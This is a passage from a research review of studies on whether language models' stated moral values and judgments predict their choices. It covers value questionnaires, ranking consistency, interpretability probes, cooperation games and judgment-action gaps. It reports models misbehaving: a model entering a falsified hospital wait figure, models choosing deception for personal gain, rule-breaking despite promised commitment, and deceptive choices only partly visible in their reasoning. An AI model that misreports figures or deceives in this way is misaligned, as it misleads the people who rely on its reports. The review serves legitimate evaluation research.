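*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models and people make choices that match the values they report. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, completed a questionnaire about ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power. They then chose what to do in situations from 3,000 Reddit posts, where each of four options expressed a different value. The ranking of values from the questionnaire correlated with the ranking from the choices at 0.32 for models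 and 0.41 for the 47 people tested.

So people also show a gap between general values and particular choices. The two figures are too close, and rest on too few values, to show that models are less coherent than people. The choices may also reflect which options sounded like sensible advice. Any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more, and the models' average profile correlated with the human average at 0.99, although individual people differed widely. Options written to express power may have been poor advice in most of these situations, so anyone giving good advice would seem to care little about power.

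Oliver and colleagues expect answers to the questionnaire and the vignettes to diverge, because the questionnaire is about abstract principles and the vignettes are about particular acts. A person can consider loyalty very important and still find it only slightly wrong to cheer for a rival team. A low correlation therefore means that one kind of answer is a poor guide to the other, but it doesn't show which, if either, reflects the model's norms.

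### Can a model rank wrongs?

Anyone who weighs wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with a military planner choosing among three targets. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would damage an ally's tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. Suppose a model calls the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. Each verdict may sound reasonable, but no scale of wrongness can produce all three. Scores of 3, 2 and 1, for example, would fit the first two verdicts but contradict the last. Choices are called transitive when they don't form a circle like this.

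Wasson and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2, choose the worse violation in pairs of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They used six sets of vignettes, from severe to mild, and presented every pair to each model in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. Each set of choices covered seven kinds of violation, because the researchers split care into physical and emotional harm. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, with reasoning turned off.

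In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to give every one of those answers a probability of at least 90%. A third test allowed a model to switch between several rankings, and 13 sets passed. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6.

Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the rankings are weak or unstable. But the models' choices have some structure, because they pass the first test in 60% of sets, far more often than random choices would. Seven violations make 21 pairs, and deciding each pair by coin flip would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

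However, the structure may come from the order of the options rather than from moral judgment. If the prompts always list the violations in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the order within each pair will reverse that ranking. Something close to this happened in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm went from the worst violation to the second-least bad. Across the five models, reversing the pairs changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This count includes even cases where two almost equally bad acts swapped places.

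When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the ranking did not match the model's choices in any single set. The table uses made-up probabilities for three violations to show how averaging can create a ranking.

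| Choice | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Both sets of verdicts are circular. In the first, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. The second reverses every verdict. The averages still rank A first, B second and C third.

Averaging over the two orders of a pair is useful because it removes the effect of a preference for the first option. Researchers balance response forms for the same reason. Averaging over different vignettes is harder to defend, because a model could reasonably consider a severe betrayal worse than a mild assault and a severe assault worse than a mild betrayal. Wasson and colleagues averaged over both at once. Testing each set after averaging only over the two orders would show how much of the incoherence comes from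 a preference for one position.

### Does the model distinguish moral goodness from other kinds?

A moral rating should depend on morality, not on other things people call good. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested this with 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine. They wrote four descriptions of each act with more and more grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned an unrelated object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. Models rated how moral the act was, how grammatical the sentence was or how much the object was worth.

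For most models, the moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more, and they were almost unrelated to grammar and price. Some models' grammar and price ratings, however, varied with the morality of the act described. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, but gave 9.29 to one about paying for clean water projects. Grammar ratings from large commercial models showed no such effect, but GPT-5.4 nano's price estimates correlated with the morality of the act at 0.46.

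Cho and colleagues then looked for the cause inside three smaller models. As a model reads a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers at each stage of processing. The researchers averaged these numbers over 48 sentences about good acts and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about bad ones. The difference is a pattern that is stronger when the act is good. When they reversed this pattern while the models were rating grammar or price, both kinds of rating became more accurate. The correlation between Qwen 2.5 7B's price ratings and true prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change.

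The moral pattern had therefore been interfering with the other judgments. Just removing the pattern had no reliable effect, even on moral ratings, so the researchers had to reverse it. That makes the result harder to interpret, because reversal adds an opposite signal as well as removing the original one.

### Moral content or the word "morally"?

A part of a model that changes its moral answers could respond to moral content, to any judgment of conduct, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt, so it may not be a moral sense. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) separated these possibilities in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, and kept 227 pairs after five people had checked what each was about.

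- In moral pairs, someone comforts or mocks a crying child.
- In pairs about other norms, someone greets or avoids the host of a party, or inspects or forgets a tent before a camping trip.
- In descriptive pairs, nobody's conduct is at issue, as with a good or bad harvest.

The researchers gave the models each phrase followed by "is morally" and, separately, by "is" alone. They measured how much more likely the models were to continue with approving words after the better phrase than after the worse one.

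The first experiments tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. While a model processed "mocking a crying child", Liga and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output for "comforting a crying child" and measured how much the answer changed. They had already picked out the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect whether the pair was about morality or another norm. The ratio of the shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it.

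They also disabled the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. When the prompt was just the phrase followed by "is", this removed 24% of the models' preference for the better phrase in moral pairs and 22% in pairs about other norms. Disabling ten random heads removed about 3%. The ten heads therefore contribute to moral verdicts, but they contribute about as much to verdicts on bad manners. They even had a similar role for phrases about winning or losing a raffle.

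The second set of experiments concerned features, which are patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's internal numbers. The features that had distinguished moral from neutral prompts were responding to the word "morally". They were at least 70% as active for a harvest phrase that ended in "is morally" as for a real moral pair. For moral pairs without the word, their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its usual level. Without the harvest test, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that these features detected moral content.

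The models' answers still distinguish morality from manners. When Liga and colleagues asked what a phrase was "a matter of", the models' most probable answer matched the human classification for 81% to 92% of prompts. In eight smaller models, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened verdicts on moral pairs by 2% to 11%, and in seven of them it affected other verdicts less. Moral content therefore has a small, separate effect on the verdicts.

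Sharing most of the machinery doesn't make the moral ratings invalid. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment, and Cho and colleagues found accurate moral ratings in the same models that confused morality with grammar. When measuring norms, it helps to include acts that are only rude or unwise. If a model's "moral" ratings of free riding rise and fall with its ratings of bad manners, the moral ratings may reflect general disapproval. The experiments also provide little evidence about the largest models, whose internal numbers outside researchers usually can't inspect.

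### Cooperation when it costs something

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025), nine models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. Some games were described neutrally, and others came with a moral story. In one story, the model runs a company that can train its product on private data. If only one company does this, it wins 75% of the new users, but if both do, fewer people sign up. The opponent always cooperated or always defected. The table shows how much five of the models cooperated.

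| Model | Neutral description | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 56% |
| o3-mini | 20% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 8% |

Every model cooperated more when the game had a moral story, so the story affected their choices as well as their words. Backmann and colleagues treat the rate of cooperation as a measure of moral behaviour. But a player who cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors would score only about 50%, and the students in the Nottingham study mildly approved of free riding on a known free rider. A low score could reflect a norm of reciprocity, but reciprocity would not explain a score as low as 8%, because half the opponents always cooperated.

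The study didn't collect the models' judgments of what was right, so it can't show that any of them broke its own norms. In the earlier study of a three-person game, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro condemned not contributing in almost every case, but this study tested different models. The missing experiment is to ask a model how wrong it is to contribute nothing, then have the same model play the same game in a new conversation.

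Even this comparison would need care. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the results of such games depend largely on the payoffs the experimenter chooses, and that a model may recognise a public goods game from its training data. A model that treats the game as a game theory exercise may contribute nothing because that is the textbook answer.

### Acting against one's own judgment

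*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 short scenarios to compare a model's judgment with its choice in the same situation. In one, Dana enters the average emergency wait at her hospital, which will receive a bonus if the figure is under 30 minutes. The true figure is 38, and the bonus would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. The model either reads about Dana and says which option she should choose, or takes her place and chooses for itself. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but in her place it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

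Such contradictions could come from the change of perspective, so each scenario had a control version with mundane details in place of the bonus and the threat to jobs. Among the scenarios where OLMo-3 had a stable judgment and was at least sometimes tempted, it usually chose the violation in 19%, despite having judged another option right. The figure was 10% in the control versions and 58% when the instructions ordered the model to break the norm.

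About half of the contradictions therefore occurred without any pressure, partly because the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. The 10-point increase under pressure is uncertain, since its margin of error reaches zero. A more precise measure, based on the probability of each option, showed a reliable increase of about 5 points. The 19% rate does not apply to situations in general, because the study selected scenarios partly by how the model had acted.

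The gap depends on post-training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 start from the same pre-trained model, but only the first showed a reliable gap. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B didn't show one either. A model's score on a moral questionnaire might therefore predict its choices after one company's post-training but not after another's.

An earlier study, by Strakhov and Claude in 2025, suggested a much larger problem. Nine models reversed 47.6% of their choices when they moved from discussing a dilemma to acting in it with software tools, according to Reblitz-Richardson. The study collected only one answer in each mode, so an unknown share of the reversals comes from ordinary variation between runs.

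### What reasoning changes

Letting OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 reason about the stakes before acting moved their choices closer to their own judgments. But reasoning didn't always lead to the kinder choice. In a separate set of scenarios, where following a written approval rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule.

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, similarly found that models favoured honesty more often when they reasoned before answering. They gave models choices such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work, with honesty costing between $1,000 and $100,000. When the models answered at once, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. A researcher who collects ratings after reasoning and actions without it will therefore find a gap between the two that comes partly from the procedure.

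A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to its choice. Yuan and colleagues removed the ending from a model's reasoning wherever it revealed the decision, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the choice. Gemini recognised 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Half the choices in the sample were honest, so Gemini was right 75% of the time overall, and its predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time (53 out of every 56). The reasoning is therefore more informative than Yuan and colleagues suggest when they describe the 53% figure as no better than chance.

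### Promises that every model makes

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked models how committed they were to following the rules before giving them a task that put those rules under pressure. Every model rated its commitment 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 in every run. Gemma then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%.

The models usually kept these promises, but because they made them every time, the promises couldn't help an operator identify the runs that would go wrong. A wrongness rating has the same weakness if every model gives fraud the highest score. Asking more specific questions, such as what the policy requires in a particular case, might help more, but the study didn't test any.

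*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the gap between judging and doing widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. It relies on stress tests designed to create conflicts between a model's goals and its principles. Such tests can show that a model with good ratings can act badly, but not how often it does so in ordinary work. People's answers to written dilemmas didn't predict what they did with the mice either, so a gap between answers and conduct is no reason to reject an instrument for models while keeping it for people. Models still call for more caution, because a company may deploy one model in thousands of places based on its answers.

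### Can researchers use questionnaires built for people?

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers should not use human tests to evaluate models. Psychologists calibrate a test to a particular population, and the paper calls it an "ontological error" to assume that the score means the same thing for a model. In people, a high authority score goes along with certain political views and with harsher ratings of disobedience. These links give the score its meaning, and researchers can't assume that they hold in a model. Jung and colleagues cite two studies of personality tests in which different answers rose and fell together in models than in people.

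Others have found that such tests can work. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) criticizes them but lists several studies that reported reliable scores or evidence of validity. According to Jung and colleagues, Greg Serapio-García and colleagues found in 2023 that a personality test was highly reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. On this view, researchers can use a human questionnaire if they validate it again for each model.

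Validating a questionnaire again for language models is hard because validation normally needs a sample of individuals who differ. Nunes and colleagues used repeated conversations with one model, which differ mostly by chance. Jung and colleagues used different models, but few are available, and many of those were trained on similar text. Serapio-García and colleagues gave the models descriptions of invented people to play, so their results may show how well a model plays a character rather than what it is like without one.

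The measure of behaviour that researchers compare the scores with can also be faulty. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* notes that many studies use behavioural tasks that nobody has validated or that closely resemble another questionnaire. When a questionnaire and a task disagree, the task may be the one that fails to measure the norm.

Both sides reject applying human norms and cut-offs that nobody has checked on models, and they disagree mainly about whether questions written for people are a useful place to start. Jung and colleagues propose keeping the psychological theory but replacing the questions with tasks that resemble a model's ordinary work. Direct questions about sensitive opinions can trigger trained, cautious answers that a model doesn't give when a user asks for something practical.

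To test blame, researchers could have the model write an accident report. A teacher asks it to describe how Jenny's partner was burnt, and independent readers judge how far the report holds Jenny responsible. The researchers vary whether Jenny had been warned about the heat, and collect blame ratings from the model for the same versions in separate conversations. If the warning raises the ratings but doesn't change how far the reports hold Jenny responsible, the ratings don't predict how the model treats her when it is given a task.
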